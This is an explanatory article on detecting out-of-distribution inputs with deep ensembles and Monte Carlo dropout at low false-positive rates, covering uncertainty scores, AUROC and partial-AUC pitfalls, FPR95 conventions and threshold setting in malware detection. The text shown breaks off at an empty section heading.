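# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs at Low False-Positive Rates with Deep Ensembles and Monte Carlo Dropout

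## How can disagreement between networks reveal an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network for telling cats from dogs has two outputs, and its last step, the softmax, converts them into two probabilities that sum to 1. The network has no output for "neither", so if someone gives it a photograph of an airplane, it still divides the probability between cat and dog, and may well assign 0.98 to dog.

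An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An OOD input may show a new class, come from a different dataset or consist of random noise.

A classifier can be given an extra class for "anything else", but its builder would need to know beforehand what sort of unfamiliar input will arrive, and often nobody does. In a small test reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a standard 18-layer image network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are much like cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. Many researchers therefore leave the list of classes unchanged and look for signs of unfamiliarity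 in the predictions.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores for inputs that seem less familiar. The operator sets a threshold. Inputs that score below it keep the classifier's label, and those that score above it go to a person. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) envision this arrangement in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, with human experts reviewing the inputs the system rejects. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) study networks that outline structures in medical scans, where a high uncertainty score can trigger referral to a specialist.

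The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it correctly flags. For example, if a test set holds 1,000 ID inputs and 200 OOD inputs, a threshold that flags 10 ID inputs and 120 OOD inputs has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 60%. A lower threshold might flag 50 ID inputs and 160 OOD inputs, for an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 80%. Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, so choosing one involves a trade-off between them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Everett and colleagues focus on the part of the curve where the FPR is at most 1%, and measure it with a partial area.

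Readers have to check which class a paper counts as positive. Li and colleagues report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Across 14 models with ImageNet photographs as the ID data, scores computed from a single network's outputs had an average FPR@95 above 60%. With OOD as the positive class, the same result is a TPR below 40% at an FPR of 5%.

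### Getting many predictions for one input

Comparing predictions from several networks may reveal an unfamiliar input, because the training data should lead the networks to similar answers on familiar inputs but do not force them to agree on others.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple, non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. An engineer trains several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training set. Each training run uses a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At test time, each network receives the same input and produces its own class probabilities, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these probabilities.

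Every member has to learn from the same data, a condition that is easy to violate in practice. Kirscher and colleagues examined 14 papers on medical image segmentation from 2020 to 2025. Ten reported using a deep ensemble, but in seven of those the members came from cross-validation, which withholds a different part of the data from each network. Disagreement among such networks partly reflects which examples each one missed. In a controlled comparison of five-member ensembles, true deep ensembles matched the cross-validation ensembles in accuracy and were better at flagging failed segmentations, though neither type was consistently better on data from a shifted source.

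Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting by setting a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The same input then passes through the network several times, with different units set to zero each time, and each pass gives a somewhat different prediction.

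The two methods combine easily. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, proposed an ensemble of dropout networks after finding gaps in the uncertainty of a single dropout network. Everett and colleagues call this combination a dropout ensemble. They use five networks and make ten dropout passes through each, which gives 50 predictions per image.

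### The Bayesian reading

One trained network is one setting of the weights, and the training data usually leave many other settings that fit about as well. Bayesian statistics handles this by putting a probability distribution over the weights: a prior $p(w)$ before any data, and a posterior $p(w \mid D)$ after the dataset $D$. A prediction for input $x$ then averages over all settings, in proportion to their posterior probability:

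$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so deep ensembles and MC dropout approximate it with an average over a few weight settings. The quality of the approximation depends on how well those settings represent the posterior.

The argument for MC dropout relies on variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the true posterior. Smith and Gal write the weights of each layer as a matrix multiplied by random zeros and ones. Training adjusts the matrix, and each new dropout pattern is a draw from the approximating distribution. These draws all cluster around one trained solution. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude that MC dropout therefore tends to underestimate uncertainty, particularly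 far from the training data. They add that the dropout rate affects both the strength of regularization during training and the size of the measured uncertainty, so an engineer cannot tune the two separately.

Networks from different random starts usually end up in different modes, which are regions of good weight settings separated by bad ones. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that this makes a deep ensemble an approximate Bayesian average over several modes. The approximation is rough because an ensemble counts every member equally, whereas an exact average would give more weight to the more probable solutions. Everett and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their 50 predictions would recover the true posterior average only if all the solutions were equally likely. They argue for the dropout ensemble on the grounds that the separate networks reach different modes and dropout samples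 the neighbourhood of each.

### What the predictions cost

MC dropout requires one training run and, with $S$ passes, $S$ times the usual computation per input. A deep ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies training, storage and test-time computation by $M$. A dropout ensemble requires $M$ training runs and $M \times S$ passes per input, so the design used by Everett and colleagues requires ten times as much computation per image as a plain five-member ensemble.

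Training took little compute by current standards. On Nvidia V100 processors, five ordinary networks took about 0.2 GPU-hours for MNIST (handwritten digits), 1.25 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 14 for a 200-class portion of ImageNet at full resolution. Needing five times the training can still rule the method out for a model whose single training run already strains the budget. Gillis and Trappenberg note that returns diminish beyond five members.

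### From fifty predictions to one score

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. For a prediction $p$ over $C$ classes it is

$$H[p] = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. It equals 0 when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all classes are equally probable. With two classes the maximum is 0.693.

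Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the single predictions for one input and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy of the average, $H[\bar p]$, is the predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty. It splits into two parts:

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H[p_i] + \mathrm{MI}$$

The first part is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty inside each single prediction. Researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. What remains is the mutual information (MI) between the label and the weights, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. The Monte Carlo formula for it is a subtraction:

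$$\mathrm{MI} \approx H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H[p_i]$$

For a deep ensemble $N = M$, for MC dropout $N = S$, and for a dropout ensemble $N = M \times S$. Smith and Gal explain MI as the expected information gained about the weights from learning the input's true label. If all plausible weight settings give the same prediction, the label would not help to choose between them, so MI is zero.

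Five networks and two classes are enough to show how the two scores behave.

| Predictions of the five networks | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Three (0.99, 0.01), two (0.01, 0.99) | (0.598, 0.402) | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Three (0.7, 0.3), two (0.3, 0.7) | (0.54, 0.46) | 0.690 | 0.611 | 0.079 |

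All five networks may give even odds for an ordinary ID input that is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. In this case, the networks agree. If three networks instead give one class a probability near 1 and two give the other class a probability near 1, they disagree, but the averaged prediction is almost the same, so only MI distinguishes the two cases.

This matters a good deal under a tight limit on false alarms. Suppose 2% of ordinary inputs are as ambiguous as the 1-or-7 digit, with a predictive entropy of 0.693. Any entropy threshold low enough to catch the split ensemble, at 0.674, also flags all of those inputs. The FPR is then at least 2%, so a 1% limit can't be met. The MI is 0 for the ambiguous inputs and 0.618 for the split ensemble, so a threshold between these values catches the split ensemble without flagging the ambiguous inputs. Real photographs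 are often ambiguous too. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet images to which several labels apply had markedly higher uncertainty than other ID images, and that scores from a single network's outputs separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

If all five networks give (0.99, 0.01), neither predictive entropy nor MI flags the input. Smith and Gal point out that MI can never exceed predictive entropy, so MI must be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. If the airplane shares the features all five networks use to separate dogs from cats, they all confidently classify it as a familiar animal, and adding a sixth network that makes the same prediction would not help detect it.

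The mildly split ensemble in the last row shows a weakness of MI. Its networks favour opposite classes, three against two, as in the second row, but MI is about an eighth as large because each network is less confident. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who showed that MI can understate epistemic uncertainty when the members' predictions are diffuse but different. They also call the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the chosen model class and features.

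The same algebra splits a dropout ensemble's MI into the disagreement between networks, after averaging the passes within each, and the average disagreement among the passes of a single network. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, similarly split MI into a part due to the training data and a part due to the random seed. They simulate fresh training sets by reweighting the original examples and train several networks on each. A deep ensemble keeps its data fixed, so it captures only the part due to the seed. That part was the larger one in their experiments, which would help explain why such a crude method works. The supporting theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true label probabilities, but it is hard to say what those probabilities would be for an airplane when the only labels are cat and dog.

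### Kinds of unfamiliar input

How often an OOD input produces disagreement depends on how it differs from the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the appearance of the inputs changes, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. For the cat-dog classifier, a cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift because "cat" is still the correct label, while the airplane is a semantic shift because neither label is correct.

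Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag the cartoon. Under the broad definition, the cartoon is OOD and flagging it is correct. *COOkeD* (2025) counts such inputs as ID, on the grounds that a good classifier should label them correctly, which makes flagging them a false positive. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

Semantic shifts also vary in how far the new inputs are from the training data. Near-OOD inputs belong to new classes but resemble the training data, as a wolf would for the cat-dog classifier. Far-OOD inputs belong to new classes and also look different. For an ImageNet network, *probly* (2026) uses SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Textures as far-OOD data. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and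 trucks, which did not require it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, a detector that measured distances between the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Everett and colleagues test mostly on far-OOD inputs. They pair handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs with house numbers, and add Gaussian noise as a further OOD set in every experiment. These inputs should be easy to detect, so success would be weak evidence about near-OOD inputs, and failure would be more telling.

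### Present standing

Deep ensembles still have a better reputation than MC dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning and give them their top grade for OOD detection. They give MC dropout the middle grade, clearly above the common baseline of using a single network's highest class probability. They also give the top grade to a few methods that need only one pass through one network, such as those that measure how densely the training data fill the region of feature space around an input. The grades are rough because, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress, they draw on studies with different architectures, datasets and shifts. They also stress that the lead of ensembles narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities match how often they are right.

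*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports using mutual information as the score. It compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and mutual information separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs most reliably, though the result can depend on the type of shift and the set-up. However, most of the evidence for these rankings is AUROC, which averages the true-positive rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A method can have the highest AUROC and still detect few OOD inputs when only 1% of in-distribution inputs may be flagged.

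## What does a detection score at a 1% false-positive rate mean?

Most inputs a deployed classifier receives are ID, so even a small FPR produces many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them are OOD, and the detector catches 90 of these. At an FPR of 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so only 1.8% of the inputs it flags are OOD. If it catches the same 90 at an FPR of 1%, it raises 999 false alarms, and 8.3% of the inputs it flags are OOD.

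| FPR | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The share of flags that are right is the precision. It depends on the TPR, the FPR and the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of all inputs that are OOD:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

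With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, half of the flags are correct only if OOD inputs make up about 1.1% of all inputs, eleven times the share in the example. The table also favors the stricter thresholds because it keeps the TPR at 90%. If lowering the FPR from 5% to 1% reduced the number of OOD inputs detected from 90 to 50, precision would be 4.8%.

False alarms also account for nearly all of the reviewers' work. At one minute per flagged input, the reviewers in the example need about 85 hours at an FPR of 5% and 18 hours at 1%. Catching all 100 OOD inputs instead of 90 would add only ten minutes. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers therefore has to determine how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, then check how many OOD inputs the detector catches within that limit.

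### Why 1%?

Everett and colleagues give two reasons for a limit of 1%. First, they say that users often consider a system with many false alarms unacceptable or unreliable, citing a 1991 article by Burns on human factors in real-time systems. Second, they quote 1% as an acceptable "error in a routine operation where care is required" from Kirwan's 1994 guide to human reliability assessment, the field that estimates how often people make mistakes in a task.

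A tolerable rate of human error is weak support for choosing exactly 1%, because it is not the same as a tolerable rate of false alarms, and the workload at any given FPR depends on how many inputs arrive. Everett and colleagues note that some applications require an FPR of 0.1% or less, and they cite earlier work on spam and malware, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Still, 1% is a reasonable starting point, and they knew of no earlier study that had tested uncertainty-based OOD detection in this range.

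A strict limit on false positives is harder to defend where a missed out-of-distribution input could cause an accident. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that in safety-critical applications, keeping misses low would matter more than a high AUROC. The same survey warns that too many false positives would make the system too slow and lead operators to distrust it.

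### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. It weights all false-positive rates equally, so the range up to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore detect very different fractions of out-of-distribution inputs in that range.

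Consider two artificial detectors:

- Detector A gives 96% of OOD inputs a higher score than any ID input, and gives the other 4% a lower score than any ID input. Its ROC curve starts at a TPR of 0.96 and stays flat, so the area is 0.96.
- Detector B gives 4% of ID inputs a higher score than any OOD input, and ranks every OOD input above the other 96% of ID inputs. Its TPR is 0 until the FPR reaches 4%, then jumps to 1, so the area is again 0.96.

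With the 100,000 inputs from before and an FPR of 1%, detector A catches 96 of the 100 OOD inputs. Detector B catches none, so its reviewers check 999 ordinary inputs without finding an OOD input. At an FPR of 5%, detector B is slightly better, catching all 100 while detector A catches 96.

Real detectors can resemble detector B. When the score is predictive entropy, ambiguous ID inputs like the digit that could be a 1 or a 7 can account for all the false positives allowed at a 1% rate, yet they lower AUROC only slightly if they make up only a few percent of ID inputs.

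Privacy researchers found the same problem with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that these attacks can score well on average accuracy yet fail to identify any training records at realistic thresholds, as recounted in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). The forum post *PSA* compares two attacks, one that extracts a sensitive bit with certainty for 1 person in 1,000 and guesses for everyone else, and another that does very slightly better than chance on everybody. Both can have an AUROC of about 0.5005, but only the first is a serious threat.

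The post adopts a remedy from privacy research, which is to report the TPR at fixed low FPRs, such as 0.1% and 0.001%, and to draw ROC curves on logarithmic axes. On a linear axis, FPRs up to 1% occupy only the first hundredth of the plot's width. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much width as the range from 10% to 100%.

OOD research has been slow to follow. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) still describes AUROC as the standard metric, and the OOD comparison in *probly* reports mean AUROC. Even Li and colleagues, who argue that the approach is misconceived, use AUROC for much of their evidence.

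### The two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report FPR95, also written FPR@95, next to AUROC. It usually refers to missed OOD inputs, although the name suggests a rate of false alarms.

The confusion comes from the choice of positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution (ID) inputs as positive. Under this convention, FPR95, which Li and colleagues report, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

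The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which lists FPR95 among the usual metrics for images, uses this reading, as do newer papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). This reading is common but far from universal. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID as positive, but its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD as positive because machine learning conventionally gives that role to the anomalous class. FPR95 then means the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, also uses FPR95 for false alarms on clean inputs.

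Some papers are inconsistent about whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *GOLD* (2025) first describes FPR95 as the false-positive rate for OOD examples when 95% of ID examples are accepted, and a few lines later as the probability of mistaking an ID input for OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as positive but defines FPR95 as the FPR when 95% of ID data are correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would give every detector an FPR95 of 5%, because the false positives would be the remaining 5% of ID data.

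The difference can reverse a ranking, as detectors A and B show.

| Measure (lower is better) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| OOD missed when 5% of ID is flagged (FPR95, ID positive) | 4% | 0% |
| ID flagged when 95% of OOD is caught (FPR95, OOD positive) | 0% | 4% |
| OOD missed when 1% of ID is flagged | 4% | 100% |

With ID as the positive class, detector B has the better FPR95, but it is useless when at most 1% of ID inputs may be flagged as OOD. To match that limit, the measure must fix ID acceptance at 99% instead of 95%. By analogy, it could be called FPR99. Subtracting it from 1 gives the TPR at a 1% FPR with OOD as the positive class.

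If a paper treats ID as positive, its published FPR95 sets an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs a detector can catch at a 1% false-positive rate. A stricter threshold can never catch more OOD inputs, so a detector that misses 60% of them at a 5% false-positive rate misses at least 60% at 1%. Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores from a single network's outputs, so those scores caught, on average, fewer than 40% of OOD inputs at 1% too. FPR95 doesn't set a lower limit, so the share caught at 1% could be as low as 0.

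A low FPR limits false alarms only if OOD is the positive class, which varies between papers. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports the share of correct classifications at a chosen FPR but treats ID as positive, so a low FPR there means that few OOD inputs are mistaken for ID.

### From partial area to catch rate

Everett and colleagues report McClish's standardised partial AUC from 1989. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score*, the option `max_fpr` computes this measure from an FPR of 0 up to the chosen value. The user has to label OOD inputs as the positive class for this option to limit false alarms. If ID inputs are positive instead, a setting of 0.01 limits how many OOD inputs are accepted and leaves false alarms unlimited. Ordinary AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores reversed.

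Let $A$ be the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and 0.01. A perfect detector has a TPR of 1 throughout, so $A$ is 0.01. For random guessing, TPR equals FPR, and $A$ is the area of a small triangle, $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$. McClish's formula rescales the area so that these two cases score 1 and 0.5:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{A - 0.00005}{0.01 - 0.00005}\right]$$

The scale makes weak detectors look respectable, because a detector that catches almost nothing already scores 0.5. Converting the score into a catch rate avoids this. Dividing $A$ by 0.01 gives the average TPR over the range, and solving the formula for it gives

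$$\text{average TPR} = 0.005 + 0.995\,(2S - 1)$$

A good shortcut is to double the score and subtract 1.

| Standardised partial AUC | Average TPR up to 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 0.53 | about 6% |
| 0.62 | about 24% |
| 0.75 | about 50% |
| 0.92 | about 84% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Everett and colleagues report in their abstract that their training method raises the score from near-random guessing to at least 0.75. A score of 0.75 means that the detector catches half of the OOD inputs, averaged over the range of false-positive rates. Rounding a score to two decimals makes the TPR uncertain by about one percentage point.

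The TPR at an FPR of exactly 1% is at least as high as that average, and may be much higher, because TPR never decreases as FPR increases. For example, a detector that catches 50% of OOD inputs at every FPR up to 1% scores 0.75, and so does one that catches none at FPRs up to 0.5% and all of them above that. The second detector is much better for an operator working at an FPR of 1%, but useless for one who needs 0.1%.

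### The range of the measure

Everett and colleagues make two statements about the measure that need correcting. They write that it lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for random guessing. It does stay within those bounds, but it can't come anywhere near 0. A detector that catches no OOD inputs up to an FPR of 1% has $A = 0$, and the formula gives

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{0.00005}{0.00995}\right] \approx 0.4975$$

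This is the lowest possible score, and it rounds to 0.50. Detector B would have exactly this score, despite its AUROC of 0.96. A detector that consistently ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs would also have this score, but its AUROC would be far below 0.5, which would reveal the problem. Everett and colleagues report several scores of 0.50, and we can't tell from those figures alone whether the detector was guessing or was reliably wrong.

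They also write that the measure can't exceed AUROC, because TPR rises with FPR. The argument is sound for the average TPR: the average over the lowest 1% of a rising curve can't exceed the average over the whole curve, which is the AUROC. But McClish's rescaling then pushes the number up. For a curve that stays flat at a TPR of 0.9, AUROC is 0.90 and $A$ is 0.009, so

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{0.009 - 0.00005}{0.00995}\right] \approx 0.95$$

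Standardised partial AUC and AUROC are on different scales, so a standardised partial AUC of 0.92 is not necessarily better or worse than an AUROC of 0.95 from another paper.

Both statements would be true of the average TPR before rescaling, which can be 0 and never exceeds AUROC. But random guessing would then score 0.005, not the 0.5 that Everett and colleagues give. Their reported scores never fall below 0.50, which fits McClish's scale, so the error seems to be in the description rather than the calculation.

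Other fields use the average without rescaling it. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) reports a partial AUC for FPRs up to 10%, computed as the share of pairs in which an anomalous sound scores higher than a normal sound from the highest-scoring tenth. Random guessing scores about 0.05 on that scale. A partial AUC of 0.50 in that paper means that a detector catches half of the anomalies on average, while the same value in Everett and colleagues' rescaled results means that it catches almost none.

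### Other ways to score a detector

The simplest alternative is the TPR at an FPR of exactly 1%, which is the share of OOD inputs the detector flags at that limit. It needs no conversion and doesn't depend on the base rate. Anyone who knows roughly how common OOD inputs are can use it to estimate precision. However, it describes only one point on the curve, and a threshold chosen on held-out data will rarely give an FPR of exactly 1% on new inputs. A partial area covers the neighbouring FPRs too, but about 90% of the range in McClish's measure lies between 0.1% and 1%, so it provides little information about performance at FPRs below 0.1%.

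A cosmology competition deals with this by spacing the FPRs logarithmically. In *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to spot simulated maps of matter in the universe that come from different physical assumptions than the training maps, with no OOD examples to learn from. The score is the mean TPR at 100 FPRs between 0.1% and 5%. About 59 of these are below 1%, compared with about 18 if the spacing were even. Dai and colleagues chose the range to match the significance levels that scientists use, from weak evidence at 5% to roughly three standard deviations at 0.1%. Random scores earn 0.0128. Of their three baselines, a traditional statistical analysis scored 0.21, an autoencoder (a network that compresses a map and reconstructs it) 0.13, and a convolutional network 0.11, so even the best caught only about a fifth of the OOD maps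 on average.

Another option is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, another name for TPR. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends the area under this curve, AUPR, when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then be too optimistic. But precision depends on the base rate in the test set, and test sets often contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than an operator would see. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID test images, and two of its near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, have 49,000 and 5,879 images. A detector with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 98% on SSB-hard and 87% on NINCO. In the stream with 100 OOD inputs per 100,000, the same detector would have a precision of 4.8%.

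AUPR is therefore useful only when the test set has a realistic base rate or the paper gives results for several base rates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports average precision separately for each share of OOD inputs. The choice of positive class matters here too. If ID is the positive class and 99.9% of inputs are ID, a detector that accepts every input has a precision of 99.9%.

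*OOD-RL-Bench* compared detectors on nine types of anomaly. On eight of them, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at a 95% TPR, so AUROC may often be good enough for choosing a detector. But a comparison at a fixed TPR provides no direct evidence about how detectors rank when the FPR is limited to 1%.

In theory, the best score on all of these measures is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how much more probable the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. Paplhám and colleagues explain that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR. A detector trained only on ID data can't compute the ratio because $p_{\text{ood}}$ is unknown.

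For a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret, meaning how much worse the model's prediction is than the best possible one, measured by log loss. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret directly on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, using the distribution of their labels in place of the true label probabilities. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by regret and by OOD detection, and the two rankings were largely different. A low TPR at a 1% FPR is therefore good evidence that mutual information is poor at detecting the OOD inputs in the test, but much weaker evidence that it poorly estimates what the model has yet to learn about its task.

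## How should a threshold for a low false-positive rate be set and checked?

An operator with a target FPR of 1% has to choose the threshold before new inputs arrive, using scores from inputs already collected. The realised FPR is the share of new ID inputs that the threshold flags, and it can be well above or below the target.

The TPR at a 1% FPR on a test-set ROC curve is often higher than an operator could achieve. To read it off, a researcher finds the threshold that flags exactly 1% of the ID test inputs, so the realised FPR equals the target by construction. An operator can't do this because they don't know which new inputs are ID. To stay below the limit, they need a stricter threshold that leaves a margin for error, so they will catch fewer OOD inputs. The curve is still a fair way to compare how well two detectors rank inputs, which is what the partial AUC of Everett and colleagues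 measures.

### Thresholds for malware detectors

Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, objected that every earlier malware paper they knew of had either taken its threshold from the test set or not explained where it came from. In malware detection, a false positive is a harmless file that the detector flags. Harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1, and production systems need a false-positive rate of 0.1% at most, preferably 0.001%. Nguyen and Raff later co-wrote the image study with Everett.

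They used the two largest public collections. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious, and every test file first appeared after all the training files. The Sophos collection, SOREL-20M, has 20 million files, including 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing, of which 2,834,441 are harmless.

On EMBER2018, they tested both a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes and a logistic regression on short byte sequences, each with 16 MC dropout passes. They also tested an ensemble of 16 LightGBM models, each of which combines many decision trees. On Sophos, they tested an ensemble of five neural networks and one of five LightGBM models, with a different random seed for each member.

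They set each threshold on validation data, or by cross-validation for EMBER2018, which has no validation set. They aimed for 90% of the target false-positive rate to leave a margin. The table shows some results for thresholds on the plain ensemble prediction.

| Data and ensemble | Target FPR | Realised FPR | TPR | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018, LightGBM | 1% | 1.81% | 88.1% | 0.08 |
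| EMBER2018, LightGBM | 0.1% | 0.155% | 69.5% | 0.15 |
| Sophos, LightGBM | 1% | 1.18% | 80.6% | 0.63 |
| Sophos, LightGBM | 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.03 |
| Sophos, neural networks | 1% | 0.87% | 97.8% | 0.98 |
| Sophos, neural networks | 0.1% | 0.097% | 94.4% | 0.94 |
| Sophos, neural networks | 0.001% | 0.0004% | 80.2% | 0.80 |

The LightGBM overshoots are too large to be due to chance. EMBER2018 has 100,000 harmless test files, so a 1% FPR would produce about 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 31. The ensemble raised 1,805. The most likely reason is that the test files are newer than the files used to set the threshold.

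Nguyen and colleagues also compared the TPR from a threshold set on the test set with the TPR from one set on the validation set. For some models and datasets, the relative error exceeded 30%, and it generally grew as the FPR fell. The neural networks on Sophos had the smallest errors, partly because the dataset is large. When the researchers shrank the validation set, the errors grew and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate.

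The last column of the table is a score they devised to penalise overshooting:

$$C = \mathrm{TPR} - \frac{\max(\text{realised FPR} - \text{target FPR},\, 0)}{\text{target FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11%, $C$ is 0.8 if the target FPR was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%. The trade-off between false positives and missed malware is arbitrary, since a realised FPR of twice the target lowers $C$ as much as missing every malicious file. $C$ can also rank a useless detector above others. On EMBER2018 at a target of 0.01%, the plain logistic regression flagged nothing and scored 0, higher than the negative scores of its uncertainty-adjusted versions. Nguyen and colleagues concede that this amounts to having no antivirus. It's better to report the realised FPR and the TPR side by side.

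Averaging several similar predictions helped most at low FPRs. Compared with the average single model, it raised AUC by a median of 0.4% and the partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.1% by a median of 11%. The gains in partial AUC ranged from none for the logistic regression, which had a partial AUC of 0 with or without averaging, to 24% for the network that reads raw bytes. For LightGBM on EMBER2018, the average TPR at FPRs up to 0.1% rose from about 54% to about 61%.

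We can infer little about OOD detection from these gains. The score was the averaged probability that a file is malware, not MI, and the models were trained on labelled examples of both classes. Most of the malware in the EMBER2018 test set also came from families in the training data, and only 363 test files belonged to new families. Uncertainty tended to be higher for those files than for malware from known families with the byte-reading network and the LightGBM ensemble, but mostly not with the logistic regression. Nguyen and colleagues show this by comparing distributions of uncertainty, and don't report a TPR at a low FPR for this comparison.

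They adjusted the malware score for uncertainty by adding functions of mutual information and expected entropy, with weights fitted on the validation data. For the neural networks on Sophos, at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best version raised the true-positive rate from 94.4% to 94.7%. The adjustment had a larger effect on LightGBM's false alarms, where one version lowered the realised false-positive rate from 0.149% to 0.097% and slightly raised the true-positive rate.

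### How many inputs it takes

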